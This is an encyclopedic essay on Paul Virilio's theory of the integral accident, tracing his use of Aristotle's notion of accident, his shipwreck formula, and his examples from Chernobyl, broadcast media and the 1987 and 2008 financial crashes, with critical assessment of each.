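# Paul Virilio's concept of the integral accident

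## What did Virilio mean by an accident?

The integral accident is an idea in the work of Paul Virilio (1932–2018), a French urbanist and theorist of technology. Virilio held that every invention brings its own kind of accident, as the ship brought the shipwreck, and that fast worldwide systems bring an accident that happens everywhere at once. The second claim builds on the first, and both depend on what he meant by "accident", a word he took from Aristotle and used in more than one sense.

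As a child during the Second World War, Virilio lived in Nantes under German occupation and Allied bombing. In *Paul Virilio*, a 2010 interview with Caroline Dumoucel for *Vice*, he described the Germans living nearby as enemies and the Allies bombing the city as friends. During raids his family lay in open fields, because burst water pipes had drowned people in their cellars. He later worked in stained glass, designed a bunker-like church in Nevers with the architect Claude Parent, and directed the École Spéciale d'Architecture in Paris. Fabbri's obituary, *Paul Virilio, 1932–2018*, calls him an urbanist first and foremost and traces his thinking about speed and cities to the war and the destruction of Nantes.

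In *Speed and Politics* (1977), Virilio called the study of speed and its effects on society and politics "dromology", from the Greek *dromos*, a race or racecourse. According to Verso Books' *Paul Virilio (1932 – 2018)*, the book argues that industrial-scale war became possible once armies could move ever more people and objects across ever larger territories, ever faster. In his later writing, Virilio turned to "real time", transmission with no noticeable delay, which lets distant people and machines act on one another at once. He connected both ideas to accidents, and told Dumoucel that for him an accident is "the event of speed".

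### Substance and accident in Aristotle

For Aristotle, a substance is a thing that exists in its own right, such as a man or a horse. An accident is something that is true of a substance but not part of what the substance is. He gives the word two senses in *Metaphysics*, book Delta, chapter 30.

In one of Aristotle's senses, an accident is whatever attaches to a thing "neither of necessity nor usually". For example, a man digging a hole for a plant finds treasure, or a storm drives a sailor off course to the island of Aegina. The sailor arrives because of the storm rather than anything in his own nature, and Aristotle says that an accident of this sort has only a chance cause, meaning an indefinite one. A property can also be an accident in this sense, as when a musical man is pale, since musicians are not usually pale.

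In the other sense, an accident is something that belongs to a thing in virtue of itself but is not part of its essence. For example, the angles of every triangle add up to two right angles because of what triangles are, though the definition of a triangle does not mention this. Aristotle adds that accidents of this kind may be eternal, but chance accidents never are.

In book Epsilon, chapter 2, Aristotle explains why there can be no science of the accidental, in the sense of what happens by chance. Science deals with what happens always or for the most part, since otherwise nobody could learn it or teach it. Honey-water usually helps a patient with a fever, so a doctor can know that it does. Cold weather in the hottest weeks of summer follows no such rule. If an exception did follow a rule, for instance if the usual thing failed to happen at new moon, it would not be accidental, because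 it too would happen always or for the most part.

A parallel chapter in book Kappa applies this to the crafts. Aristotle writes that architecture is not concerned with whether the people who use a house will have a painful life in it, because each art is concerned only with its proper end. By the same reasoning, a shipwright's knowledge covers ships that sail, but not what happens to one of them off Aegina. Virilio objected to leaving accidents out of the maker's knowledge in this way.

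### From the ship to the shipwreck

In *Pure War* (1983), a book of conversations with the critic Sylvère Lotringer, Virilio starts from the traditional doctrine that substance is necessary and accident is relative and contingent. He then says that accident is becoming necessary and substance relative and contingent.

Virilio starts from the idea that each technology brings a new type of accident into the world: "The invention of the boat was the invention of shipwrecks." People had drowned before there were boats, but not in shipwrecks. Likewise, the railway brought the derailment, and the highway brought the pile-up of three hundred cars. He came to call this type of accident the original accident.

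Virilio also says that a technology "programs" its accident. In Aristotle's example, a storm causes the sailor's trouble, but Virilio places the source of the trouble in the ship itself, since a loaded hull floats only as long as it keeps the water out.

Virilio infers from this that if the ship carries the wreck within it, the wreck is necessary and the ship's staying afloat is contingent. *The Museum of Accidents*, his essay in *Art Press* of April 1986, applies this reversal to the American space shuttle Challenger, which had exploded in front of a television audience a few months earlier. The launch combined a sophisticated shuttle, two boosters that he thought little different from wartime V2 rockets, and an enormous container of liquid hydrogen. He writes that with such a mixture, the real accident was that it lifted off.

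Virilio wanted people to pay equal attention to technologies and their accidents. He argued that acquiring a tool also means acquiring a particular danger, and that wisdom begins with awareness of the "symmetry between substance and accident". He wrote the essay for the opening of the science museum at La Villette in Paris, and complained that such museums show the successes of science and hide its breakdowns. Under his plan, a maritime museum would give shipwrecks as much space as ships.

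The call for equal attention does not depend on the reversal. A naval architect can accept that designing a ship includes designing against its loss and still think that each loss is contingent. Virilio himself did not keep to the reversal. The passage in *Pure War* ends by defining substance as "both the object and its accident", which makes the accident part of the substance instead of swapping the two. In 2010 he told Dumoucel, in his own voice, that substance is necessary and accidents are contingent, which is the old doctrine. Richer (2021), in *Paul Virilio, l'accident comme ressource immatérielle*, quotes him taking yet another position, that it is urgent to revisit that doctrine.

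Virilio also stretched the meaning of "accident". In the 1986 essay he included weapons, arguing that war takes disaster as its principle because armies make missiles smaller and more destructive. But a deliberate wreck, such as one caused by a torpedo, is not an accident in Aristotle's sense of chance. In Aristotle's example, a sailor's landing on Aegina is an accident only because he was not trying to get there. In the 2010 interview Virilio included love at first sight and winning the lottery. He also said that inventing the plane meant inventing the breakdown as well as the crash, and gave the example of aircraft grounded by volcanic ash.

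The formula changed little over these years. Real Life's *inventing the shipwreck* quotes it from *Open Sky* (1997), where Virilio uses it to urge people to examine the "hidden face" of new technologies before it becomes apparent. The Philosophical Salon's *Pure Jet Lag* (2018) cites it from *Politics of the Very Worst* (1999), along with the explanation that every technology "carries its own negativity".

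### Do simulators refute Aristotle?

In the 1986 essay, Virilio directly attacks Aristotle's dictum that there is no science of accidents, arguing that it no longer holds because simulators now amount to such a science. They let engineers watch a simulated failure before the real machine fails, so that people expose the accident "in order not to be exposed to it".

An engineer might run a simulated cargo ship through higher and higher waves with the load stowed in different ways, and find that it capsizes beyond a certain wave height whenever the cargo sits too high. This knowledge may save a crew, and it is what Aristotle meant by science, because it describes what happens always or for the most part under stated conditions. The badly stowed cargo corresponds to the new moon in Aristotle's example. But Aristotle denied that anyone could have scientific knowledge of a single chance event,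 such as this ship meeting that wave on a day when the loaders had been careless, and no simulator provides it. Virilio came close to granting this point in a later essay, *The Museum of Accidents* (Virilio, 2006), which reuses the old title and is reprinted from the catalogue of a 2002 exhibition. He remarks there that some carmakers run more than 400 crash tests a year and that road deaths continue.

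Statistics is a stronger challenge to Aristotle than simulators are. Spuybroek, in *Falling and Image*, calls probability theory the only conceivable candidate for a "science of accident". A rare event happens neither always nor for the most part, but its rate can be steady enough for an insurer to price, and Aristotle's division has no obvious place for a law about rare events. Such a law covers a class of voyages and can't identify which ship will sink, so it widens Aristotle's idea of science without refuting his point about the single event.

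### Does the ship make shipwreck necessary?

A ship makes shipwreck possible, but this does not show that any shipwreck must happen, since owners could in principle scrap a whole fleet before it lost a vessel. Virilio plainly means more than possibility, because the 1986 essay calls the accident improbable "and yet inevitable". ArtsJournal's *The Accidents Waiting To Happen* reports his view that the accident is bound to occur and that only its timing and consequences are now hard to predict. His claim requires only that some ships are certain to sink, given what ships are and that people continue to sail them.

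A ship's liability to sink doesn't make any particular wreck inevitable, though the formula can seem to prove that it does if Aristotle's two senses of "accident" are confused. The liability is like the triangle's angle sum: it need not appear in the definition of a ship, but it holds of every ship because of what ships are. A particular wreck in a storm is an accident in the other sense, like the landing on Aegina. Similarly, every wine glass is breakable by nature, but some never break. Yuk Hui, in *Algorithmic Catastrophe*, takes Virilio to have found a conflation of the two meanings in Aristotle himself, though the chapter in book Delta distinguishes them.

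Virilio makes a similar shift in his foreword to the 2002 exhibition *Unknown Quantity*. He credits Aristotle, without a reference, with the saying that "the accident reveals the substance", and concludes that to invent the substance is to invent the accident. In book Delta, a chance accident is caused by something other than the thing's own nature, so we learn about the storm from the landing on Aegina, but hardly anything about the sailor. Aristotle's nearest remark is probably in *On the Soul*, where he says that knowing a thing's accidents helps greatly in knowing what it is, and again uses the triangle as his example.

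The claim that some ships will sink has better support elsewhere, partly in Aristotle. In Book Epsilon of the *Metaphysics*, he argues that the accidental must exist because most things happen usually but not always. There must be exceptions, although no particular exception has to occur. Probability theory makes this idea quantitative. If each voyage has the same independent chance *p* of a wreck, the chance of at least one wreck in *n* voyages is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is one in a thousand, the chance is about 63% after 1,000 voyages and over 99% after 5,000.

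On this reading, Virilio is close to right about ships. But a wreck is nearly certain because there are many voyages and the risk stays well above zero, and neither fact follows from the idea of a ship. If builders and navigators cut the risk fast enough, or if people stop sailing, a wreck is no longer nearly certain. The reasoning is also much weaker for a system that exists in a single copy and has run for only a few years, because nobody has a good estimate of *p* for it.

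Another difficulty is that Virilio describes a change under way in his own time, saying in *Pure War* that the accident is *becoming* necessary. If shipwreck arrived with the ship, then accidents were necessary in this sense all along and there has been no reversal. To show a change, he would need evidence that accidents now differ in number, reach or speed.

### "Time is the accident of accidents"

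Virilio also borrowed an idea from antiquity that seems to supply the missing link between the accident and speed. He told Dumoucel that Aristotle said "Time is the accident of accidents". The 2002 catalogue essay quotes the same words with a note that reads "Aristotle. Physics", without book or chapter.

Spuybroek credits the phrase to Epicurus, and the ancient evidence mostly supports this. The phrase survives in *Against the Professors* (X.219) by Sextus Empiricus, a sceptic who wrote some centuries after Epicurus. Morel (2002), in *Les ambiguïtés de la conception épicurienne du temps*, points out that Sextus gives it as an interpretation of Epicurus by Demetrius Lacon, a prominent later Epicurean who probably lived from about 150 to 75 BC. In his own *Letter to Herodotus* (72–73), Epicurus says only that time is a certain kind of accident, which we connect with days and nights, with feelings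 and their absence, and with motion and rest.

Sextus was a hostile source. Bobzien (2013), in *Sextus on Time*, shows that he lays out the philosophers' accounts of time in order to bring each of them to an impasse. But Morel notes that the Epicureans were known for expounding their founder faithfully, so the wording is probably Demetrius's and the thought Epicurus's. The vocabulary also doesn't suit Aristotle, because the Greek phrase uses *symptōma*, his word for a coincidence, rather than *symbebēkos*, his usual term for an accident. Virilio's mistake is still understandable, since Epicurus's way of connecting time with motion owes a good deal to book IV of the *Physics*.

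Morel explains that the Epicurean saying calls time an accident of accidents because time belongs to things, such as motion and rest, that are themselves accidents of bodies, so it depends on what happens. Virilio quotes the saying while leading up to his claim that museums of history already anticipate the integral accident, as though time itself tended towards catastrophe. The saying doesn't imply that, nor does it imply that a faster world will have more or larger accidents. For that, he had to rely on what he could show about actual trains, reactors and networks.

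## How did Virilio move from the local to the general accident?

Virilio's early examples are local accidents, confined to one place and time. A ship sinks in one place, and a derailment hurts the people on the train and perhaps a few beside the track. By 1995 he was writing about a general accident (*accident général*), which would affect the whole world at once.

When Virilio calls an accident "general", he can mean that its harm spreads physically, as radioactive fallout does, that broadcasts expose people all over the world to it at the same moment, or that people lose a shared sense of what is real. He rarely says which sense he means, and he sometimes switches from one to another within a page. Instruments can measure fallout and surveys can count viewers, but it is much less clear what would show that a society had lost its shared sense of reality.

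### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

In March 1979 part of the core melted in a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. Little radioactivity escaped, so most of the physical damage stayed inside the plant. When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986, winds carried its fallout over much of Europe, and workers at a Swedish power station detected it before the Soviet government had announced anything. Caesium-137, one of the main contaminants, takes about thirty years to lose half its radioactivity, and some British hill farmers could not sell their sheep freely until 2012.

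Virilio's idea of the original accident applies to reactors as well as ships, since inventing the reactor also invented the meltdown. But while a shipwreck is soon over and mostly harms people who went to sea, Chernobyl harmed people in countries that had no say in how the plant was run, and its effects will outlast many of those people.

In 2008 Virilio said that Three Mile Island had started his thinking about accidents and that Chernobyl had begun the age of global ones. His earlier texts only partly fit this account. His 1986 essay on the museum of accidents came out too early to deal with Chernobyl. Fabbri's obituary, *Paul Virilio, 1932–2018*, lists the 1976 escape of dioxin from a chemical plant in Seveso, Italy, and the 2011 Fukushima disaster as turning points alongside Chernobyl.

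Virilio gives Chernobyl an important place in *La Vitesse de libération* (1995), published in English as *Open Sky*. He writes that it "prefigured" the scale of tomorrow's major accident. Radioactivity had travelled from East to West, contaminating whole continents, and he expected the coming "data highways" to produce an equally global accident.

The comparison between fallout and digital messages holds for reach but little else. Fallout takes days to travel, depends on wind and rain, and generally thins out with distance. A digital message arrives almost at once and intact at any distance. But it has no effect until a person or a machine acts on it, whereas fallout contaminates whatever it lands on.

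Virilio did not hold to the comparison either. In *Un paisaje de acontecimientos* (2000), the Spanish version of an interview with Olivier Morel about a 1996 book, he puts Chernobyl back among the local accidents. The Titanic sank in one place, he says, and Chernobyl exploded in another. Both classifications make sense, because the explosion happened in one place but the fallout spread widely. Chernobyl was local if a general accident must have no single place of origin. If widespread harm is enough, the general accident had already arrived in 1986, and it did not depend on computers.

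### From broadcasting to the accident of the real

In *L'art du moteur* (1993), Virilio extends his usual list of shipwrecks, derailments and crashes to broadcasting. He writes that radio and video waves will have "leurs catastrophes spécifiques" (their own specific catastrophes).

His examples are news that explodes like a bomb, campaigns to sway opinion and propaganda for war. Virilio had begun to use "accident" for the harm that a system does in normal operation. Unlike a derailment, which happens when a train fails, propaganda reaches its audience when the transmitter works.

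The harm is also no longer local, because the audience is everywhere. Virilio borrows the playwright and film-maker Marcel Pagnol's observation that theatre spectators each see a slightly different play, depending on their seats, while everyone in a cinema sees exactly what the camera recorded, so a thousand spectators are in effect one. Virilio extends this to billions of television viewers, each of them alone. He also says television helped cause the 1967 riots in Detroit and Newark, first by showing luxuries to people who could not afford them and then by broadcasting the unrest. The riots are a weak example of a media accident, since both began with local clashes with the police.

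He went further in an interview with the artist Louise Wilson on 21 October 1994, published in the online journal CTHEORY as *Cyberwar, God And Television*. He says there that the accident "no longer occurs in matter, but in light or in images". His example is a drinking glass, which breaks if he drops it. If he holds a virtual glass with a data glove, which lets the wearer feel objects that are not there, no glass breaks, but something has happened to the glass's reality. He calls cyberspace "an accident of the real".

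Virilio had earlier discussed simulators as a way of studying crashes safely, but in 1994 he was more interested in the fact that pilots could count hours in a flight simulator as flying experience. For him, this made a virtual flight equivalent to an actual one. He therefore preferred the word "substitution" to "simulation", his friend Jean Baudrillard's term. A simulation copies something, whereas in Virilio's view a virtual object, such as a glass, exists alongside the actual one as a second reality. The "big accident" would come when virtual reality became more powerful than actual reality.

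The flight simulator does not really support this, since the value of simulated flight still depends on actual flight. Airlines accept simulated hours because the training helps pilots fly actual aircraft, and a pilot who could land only in the simulator would soon lose the job.

Virilio is also unclear about when the general accident is supposed to happen. He first puts it in the future and calls it unlike anything in human experience. But when Wilson asks a little later what will happen when virtual reality takes the upper hand, Virilio answers, "It already has." He cites the 1991 Gulf War as evidence. He says the Second World War was global in space because the fighting spread across continents, whereas the Gulf War was very local in space but "global in time" because people everywhere watched it live.

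This is a fair description of simultaneous exposure. Virilio then moves to the loss of reality, saying that "everybody is wounded from the wound of the real". He compares this to a man's delusion that he is Napoleon, except that now the whole world is deluded. But it's not obvious why watching the same war should have this effect. A billion people who see the same pictures might share more of a reality than their grandparents did, even if the pictures mislead them about some things.

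Virilio made a better argument in the interview with Olivier Morel, where he says too much information can smother public opinion more effectively than censorship. He tells of a reporter whose newspaper sent him to Timișoara during the Romanian revolution of 1989. Television channels were presenting corpses there as victims of torture. The reporter saw the bodies, learned that these people had died in hospitals, and telephoned his editors. They told him his opinion hardly mattered, since every channel was carrying the torture story.

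Virilio got this account secondhand from another journalist, but it describes a plausible way for simultaneous exposure to damage people's grasp of the facts. Each channel's version seems to confirm the others, and nobody wants to be the exception. But the damage was not permanent, since journalists exposed the false story within weeks. They could not have done so if they had lost their sense of reality.

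### Einstein's three bombs

Virilio also described the change from matter to information through three bombs, an idea he credited to Albert Einstein. In 1994 he told Wilson that the atomic bomb disintegrates reality and that the computer bomb destroys "the principle of reality itself" and rebuilds it. For the third, the demographic bomb, he cited experts who had calculated that humanity would weigh more than the Earth in five thousand years. Steady growth of about 0.6% a year, well below the actual rate in 1994, would be enough, but people would run out of food and space long before then.

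Virilio gave Olivier Morel a slightly different version, dating Einstein's remark to the 1950s and saying that Einstein spoke of an "information" bomb, before anyone called it a computer bomb. He does not say in either interview where Einstein made the remark. His argument does not depend on Einstein's authority, because it rests on a likeness between radioactivity and interactivity, by which he means the ability of distant people and machines to act on one another.

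Since the atomic bomb had served mainly to deter war, Virilio thought that the information bomb would call for a "social" deterrence, a system of control to prevent disturbances. He regarded this control as a threat in itself, one that George Orwell had not foreseen. His worry about surveillance is reasonable, but we learn little about accidents from it, because deterrence works by influencing a decision, such as whether to attack, and nobody decides to have an accident.

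### Why would a failure have no local limit?

Virilio gave a more definite account of the danger in an article for *Le Monde diplomatique* in August 1995. *Radical Philosophy* published an English version later that year as *Red alert in cyberspace!*. In the translation quoted in Elon University's collection of internet predictions, he writes, "Computer science is not the problem, but computer communication". He attributes the risk to interactivity and the "absolute velocity" of electronic data. A payroll error on an isolated computer causes trouble in one office, but the trouble spreads if other computers immediately act on the wrong figures.

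*La Vitesse de libération* explains the reasoning behind this. A journey used to have a departure, a passage and an arrival. Trains and aircraft shortened the passage, and instant transmission also removes the departure, leaving only the arrival. People could already hear and see at a distance through the telephone, radio and television, and the new technologies also let them act there.

Delay used to keep the effects of an action local for a while. When news of a bank failure had to cross an ocean by ship, bankers on the other side carried on as usual until it arrived. Signals at the speed of light remove this delay. Light in optical fibre takes about 0.1 seconds to travel 20,000 kilometres, roughly the distance to the farthest point on Earth. For most human purposes, everyone connected to the network shares one present, which Virilio calls "world time". He concludes that accidents can no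 longer have a fixed place, because action and reaction no longer have one.

Virilio overstates his conclusion when he says that it follows "necessarily". A failure spreads only to systems that are connected to the faulty one and will accept what it sends. Fast communication was not new either. From 1866 a lasting cable under the Atlantic let merchants in London and New York exchange orders within minutes, but a clerk had to read each message before anything happened. The larger change came when machines began to act on each other's messages without a clerk. Virilio was therefore right to stress interactivity, and his argument would be stronger if it relied less on the speed of light. It shows how an accident could become general, though most computer failures still affect one firm or one service.

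The 1995 article also describes a different danger. In a second extract at Elon University, Virilio says the specific harm of the information highways is a "loss of orientation", a disturbance in people's relations with others and with the world. He predicts that reality will split into an actual and a virtual half, and that the shock will damage democracy. This is the accident of the real again, and it could happen even if the network worked faultlessly. A network failure could also do great damage without confusing people about what is real.

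### The general accident, 1995 to 1998

Virilio discusses the general accident most fully in *La Vitesse de libération*, in a chapter on the drift of the continents. Until now, he writes, each person faced specific accidents in definite places. With world time, "nous allons tous être exposés" ("we are all going to be exposed") to the "accident général". He then corrects "exposed" to "overexposed", a photographic term that returns the discussion to the media.

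Virilio also calls the general accident "l'accident des accidents", the accident of accidents, here crediting the phrase to Epicurus instead of Aristotle. He had applied the phrase to time, but now uses it for an accident that will succeed the traffic accident in importance. He puns on the French word *circulation*, which also means traffic, to say that the general accident itself circulates, whereas a car crash interrupts traffic.

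A few lines later he changes the meaning. He warns that the general accident could be set off unintentionally, so it must be an event that may or may not happen. He then explains it as the "historical accident" in which world time takes over from local time. That change is gradual and, by his own account, was already under way. Engineers might guard against the event, but a safer network could not prevent the change. In the same chapter he repeats his old reversal of substance and accident, with the accident now "absolute". He attributes this view to "the postmoderns", so it is unclear how far he shares it.

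Virilio's main illustration is a clothing manufacturer in western France. In 1988 the owner moved part of the production to Portugal, where a worker earned about 1,700 francs, compared with 7,000 in France. Portuguese wages rose by 15% the next year, so he moved to Morocco, where he came to employ nearly three hundred people, and he dropped his French subcontractors. By 1992 he was importing clothes from Korea that workers in Bangladesh had made. In 1993 he found workshops in Vietnam that paid two francs an hour, but the big purchasing groups were already there.

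The story illustrates competition well, and Virilio forecasts from it that the whole system of production will crash. But the events took five years, and the owner moved each time because of wages. Telecommunications probably made it easier to manage such distant factories, but nothing in the story happened at the speed of light. The harm spread from one business to others through trade, which is closer to the physical spread of Chernobyl's fallout than to a failure in world time.

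In *Cybermonde, la politique du pire* (1996), a book of conversations with the journalist Philippe Petit, Virilio put more weight on time. According to the publisher's summary of the English edition, *Politics of the Very Worst*, he argues that accidents have "lost all particularity" and that people can no longer tie them to historical markers such as Auschwitz or Hiroshima. In the summary's words, the result is "an accident of time", which will affect people's entire being. This goes beyond simultaneous exposure to a particular accident, such as a train crash broadcast live, because an accident of time leaves no wreckage to film.

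The interview with Olivier Morel ties the idea more closely to observable events. Virilio says the new accident will happen "everywhere and nowhere", but denies that this is metaphysics. He points out that a stock-market crash now spreads around the world almost at once, whereas in 1929 it took longer. He already uses the name "integral accident" and counts mass unemployment among its early signs, but as far as he can tell, the accident itself has not yet happened.

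Two years later, in *La bombe informatique* (1998), Virilio described the threat as "un accident de cette interactivité généralisée", an accident of this generalised interactivity. He attributed it to the constant feedback between human activities. Feedback can make a disturbance grow as well as spread. If falling prices lead computers to sell, the sales lower prices further, which leads the computers to sell more. Here the general accident depends on how connected systems affect one another, and it could happen even if everyone's sense of reality were intact.

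Cubitt's *Virilio and Total Thought* (2020) treats the train wreck, the atom bomb, the information bomb and the later "genetic bomb" as stages in one developing series. Cubitt dates the information bomb to 2000, when the English translation came out, but Virilio was already speaking of a computer bomb in 1994. Virilio's texts also follow a less regular order than the series suggests. He announced the accident of the real before he set out his theory of the general accident, and in 1995 he used Chernobyl as a model for global accidents but later called it local again.

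By 1998 Virilio still had no clear example of a general accident. In *La bombe informatique* he says only that the stock-market crash "could be the symptom" of one.

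## What makes an accident integral?

By 1998 Virilio was also calling the worldwide accident the "integral accident" (*accident intégral*). The earliest firmly dated use of the term is in an interview with the British academic John Armitage on 27 November 1997, published as *From Modernism to Hypermodernism and Beyond* (1999). An interview with Olivier Morel that also uses the term may be slightly older, since it discusses a 1996 book, but its Spanish version dates from 2000.

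Virilio told Armitage that he was preparing a book on the integral accident for the year 2000. The list of his works in *L'administration de la peur* (2010), his book of conversations with Bertrand Richard, includes no book with that title. The closest are *Ce qui arrive* (2002) and *L'Accident originel* (2005). The title of the second, translated as *The Original Accident*, returns to the older term.

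### Complete and integrating

In French, *intégral* usually means complete, as in *texte intégral* (an unabridged text) or *casque intégral* (a full-face helmet). The word is also related to the verb *intégrer*, to take something into a larger whole. Virilio uses both meanings. He told Armitage that the integral accident "is the one that integrates all others", and he also used the term for the total destruction of the world.

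The term "general accident" remained in use alongside the new name. Armitage asked about the "integral, or, generalized accident" as if the two were the same, and Virilio accepted this. He explained "general" by the speed of electronic signals, as he had in 1995. "Integral" adds the idea that one accident includes others. If every television channel in the world failed for an hour with no further effects, the accident would be general but not integral. A bank failure that brought down the shops and hospital of one town would include other accidents but remain local. Virilio usually means an accident that is general and also includes others.

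Cubitt suggests that the term may owe something to the writer Guy Debord, who argued in 1988 that an "integrated spectacle" (*spectaculaire intégré*) had absorbed two earlier forms of rule by appearances, one communist and one capitalist. The two ideas are alike in that one thing takes in what used to be separate. Virilio knew Debord's work, since he criticises it in his 2002 catalogue essay, but he does not credit Debord with the term there.

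### From deterrence to the financial crash

Virilio's first example in the 1997 interview is nuclear deterrence. He said that during the Cold War the world had reached "the dimension of the integral accident" and had stopped there. A full nuclear war, which did not happen, would have been the complete accident because it could have destroyed everything at once.

His other main example in Armitage's interview is a stock-market collapse, in which a very small event "changes everything" because fast price quotations and programmed trading spread and strengthen any trend. He called that autumn's crisis in Asia an integral accident, then corrected himself to "almost". The correction was sensible, because Thailand had abandoned its currency's fixed exchange rate on 2 July and the trouble took until late October to reach share prices in Hong Kong and New York.

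Virilio's 2002 catalogue essay defines the integral accident more fully, as an accident on a planetary scale, "capable of incorporating a whole host of incidents and disasters in a chain reaction". It would be both natural and man-made, belong to no particular technology or region, and far exceed anything that insurers now cover. As evidence that industrial societies produce such risks, he cites a study by the reinsurance company Swiss Re, which reported that man-made damage had overtaken natural damage and stood at 70%. This is weak evidence of a trend, because a few large storms can reverse the proportions, as Hurricane Katrina and others did in 2005.

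In October 2008, a month after Lehman Brothers failed, Virilio told *Le Monde* that the financial crash was the perfect integral accident because it had widespread effects and because it incorporated "the representation of all other accidents". Armitage (2008) circulated an English translation in *Paul Virilio on the Financial Crisis*. The second reason is obscure, but Virilio put it better on French radio in January 2009, when he defined the integral accident as "un accident qui entraîne des accidents", an accident that brings on accidents, as transcribed in *Il faudra demain une politique rythmologique* (Mercier and Virilio, 2010).

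Virilio adds the condition that emotions be synchronised. In the 2002 essay he writes that the standardisation of opinions began in the nineteenth century, and that live television now synchronises emotions, so that viewers across continents react together like the chorus in a Greek tragedy. In *L'administration de la peur*, he allows that this can do good, as when people give generously after a disaster, but he fears instant panic and hasty policy.

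Virilio never says whether synchronised emotion is part of the definition or only a common effect, but it can help an accident spread. In September 2007, British television showed customers queuing to withdraw their savings from the bank Northern Rock, and the pictures brought more customers to the queues. Each customer's fear was reasonable, but together their fear made the bank's position worse.

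### Do his examples fit?

Virilio's texts therefore suggest four conditions: worldwide reach, simultaneity, a chain reaction and synchronised emotion. His main examples meet them to very different degrees.

| Example | Worldwide reach | Simultaneity | Chain reaction | Synchronised emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full nuclear war | Yes | Within hours | Yes | Probably |
| 11 September 2001 | Politically, but not physically | For viewers | Through government decisions | Largely |
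| 1987 crash | Most stock markets | Within about a day | Mostly within the markets | Mainly among investors |
| 2008 crash | Yes | Over weeks and months | Yes | In part |

Nuclear war fits the concept best, but only as a possibility. It would also need to start by mistake to count as an accident in the ordinary sense. Virilio had good reason to think it might. He told Richard that Soviet SS-20 missiles had shortened the warning time in Europe so much that only computers could have reacted to an attack. A false alarm could have started a war before anyone had time to question the alarm.

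Virilio named the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an earlier case of worldwide synchronised fear, and Fabbri's obituary, *Paul Virilio, 1932–2018*, counts the destruction of the towers among the turning points of the integral accident. People all over the world watched the same pictures within minutes, but they did not all feel the same thing, and the attacks were deliberate. Steve Redhead, who edited a collection of Virilio's writings, takes him to be arguing that accidents are becoming indistinguishable from attacks. Someone watching the first tower burn could not tell which it was. The difference still matters to anyone who wants to prevent the next disaster, because an attacker, unlike a faulty valve, studies the safeguards and looks for a way round them.

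The two financial crashes are the most useful test, because Virilio explains how he thinks they happened. On the radio he said that commentators should have compared 2008 with 1987, which he called the first crash of the computerised system, and not with 1929. In his account, exchanges and banks had been linked in real time under the name "program trading", also known as the "Big Bang", and nobody could manage the resulting speed.

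Here Virilio conflated program trading, the use of computers to buy or sell large baskets of shares at once, with the Big Bang, the deregulation of the London stock exchange in October 1986. But he had good reason to connect the 1987 crash with computers. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell by 22.6%. Many large investors were using portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling more as prices fell, guided by a computer model. Virilio warned of this kind of feedback in 1998.

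Yet the damage mostly stayed in the markets, and the American economy went on growing for more than two years. In 2008 the harm spread much further but more slowly. American house prices had been falling since 2006, and banks had spent years building up investments that depended on risky mortgages. When those investments lost value, banks stopped trusting one another and cut their lending, and businesses that had never owned a mortgage security could not borrow. Virilio blamed the 2008 crash partly on "flash trading", or ultra-fast computer trading, but banks holding bad mortgages would have lost money even if they had traded slowly. He conceded to Richard that the housing bubble complicated matters.

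So the faster crash did less lasting harm, which counts against Virilio's view that speed makes an accident integral. It suggests that how much institutions owe one another matters more. Verena Conley made a similar objection at the time in *Steve Redhead' First Post* (2008), an email discussion of Virilio's ideas. Conley agreed that every technology brings its own accident, but thought this catastrophe was more economic and had more to do with what people did. Conley also asked who was experiencing it as a catastrophe, since some people were making a great deal of money from it.

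Virilio also stretched the chain reaction too far. In January 2009 he traced it from housing to the American car makers and then to newspapers, and said it would contaminate politics and military strategy. The link to cars is sound, because most car buyers need credit. Newspapers, however, had been losing readers and advertisers to the internet for years, although the recession made things worse. He then cited tensions between India and Pakistan and the fighting in the Palestinian territories, which had their own causes. An accident "integrates" another only if it helps to cause it; otherwise almost any year with more than one disaster would contain an integral accident.

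### Has it already happened?

Virilio is inconsistent about whether the integral accident has already happened. In 1997 he said that a generalised accident "does arise, and will arise" from the sum of the technosciences, his word for science that serves technology. In a later interview with Armitage about the Kosovo war of 1999, he said that the present was already the era of the integral accident, then called that war and the Asian crisis "the prelude to the integral accident". In the 2002 essay he treats it as something that people can still avoid. By 2008 he thought the perfect case had arrived, and in 2010 he told Richard, "Nous habitons l'accident du globe" ("We live in the accident of the globe").

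This is partly because Virilio changed his mind as events unfolded, and partly because he uses one name for both an event and a condition. A crash happens on certain dates, but people can live for decades in a world so connected that a crash could spread everywhere. Virilio could consistently say that the condition had arrived and the worst event had not, but he seldom separates them.

Elsewhere in the 1997 interview, Virilio quotes the French revolutionary Saint-Just as saying that if a people *can* be oppressed, it is already oppressed. He takes this to mean that "the possibility is already the reality", and applies it to surveillance and to people's growing immobility in front of screens. By the same reasoning, the integral accident would be real as soon as it became possible.

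The principle is somewhat plausible for oppression, since people who know that a ruler could punish them at will may obey before anyone threatens them. It is much less plausible for accidents. Fear of nuclear war changed people's lives and governments' budgets, but those effects are very different from what a nuclear war would have done.

The 2008 crash also does not meet a standard Virilio had set. He had told Armitage that only an integral accident could bring technical modernity to a halt, but when Mercier asked whether the electronic systems would disappear after the crash, he said no. Either the crash was not the integral accident he had forecast, or such an accident does much less than he had claimed.

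### Accidents of substance, distance and knowledge

Virilio also sorted accidents by what they damage. In *L'administration de la peur*, he says that the accident of substances came first, then the accident of distances, and that people have now entered the accident of knowledge (*l'accident des connaissances*).

The accident of substances is damage to nature, such as pollution and the exhaustion of oil. "Substance" here means material, which is narrower than Aristotle's sense. The accident of distances is harm to people's sense of scale. When travellers can cross an ocean in a few hours and messages can cross it instantly, the Earth starts to feel too small, and Virilio thought this produced a kind of mass claustrophobia. He called the study of this harm "grey ecology", as a counterpart to green ecology, and dated the idea to the Rio environmental summit of 1992.

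Virilio explains the accident of knowledge in two ways. In 2010 he describes it as what happens when human brains face processes that run in billionths of a second, too fast for anyone to follow. In the 2002 essay he calls it a "major philosophical catastrophe" that genetic engineering, the successor to atomic power, carries within it. Both accounts share the idea that science can now do things that scientists cannot properly judge.

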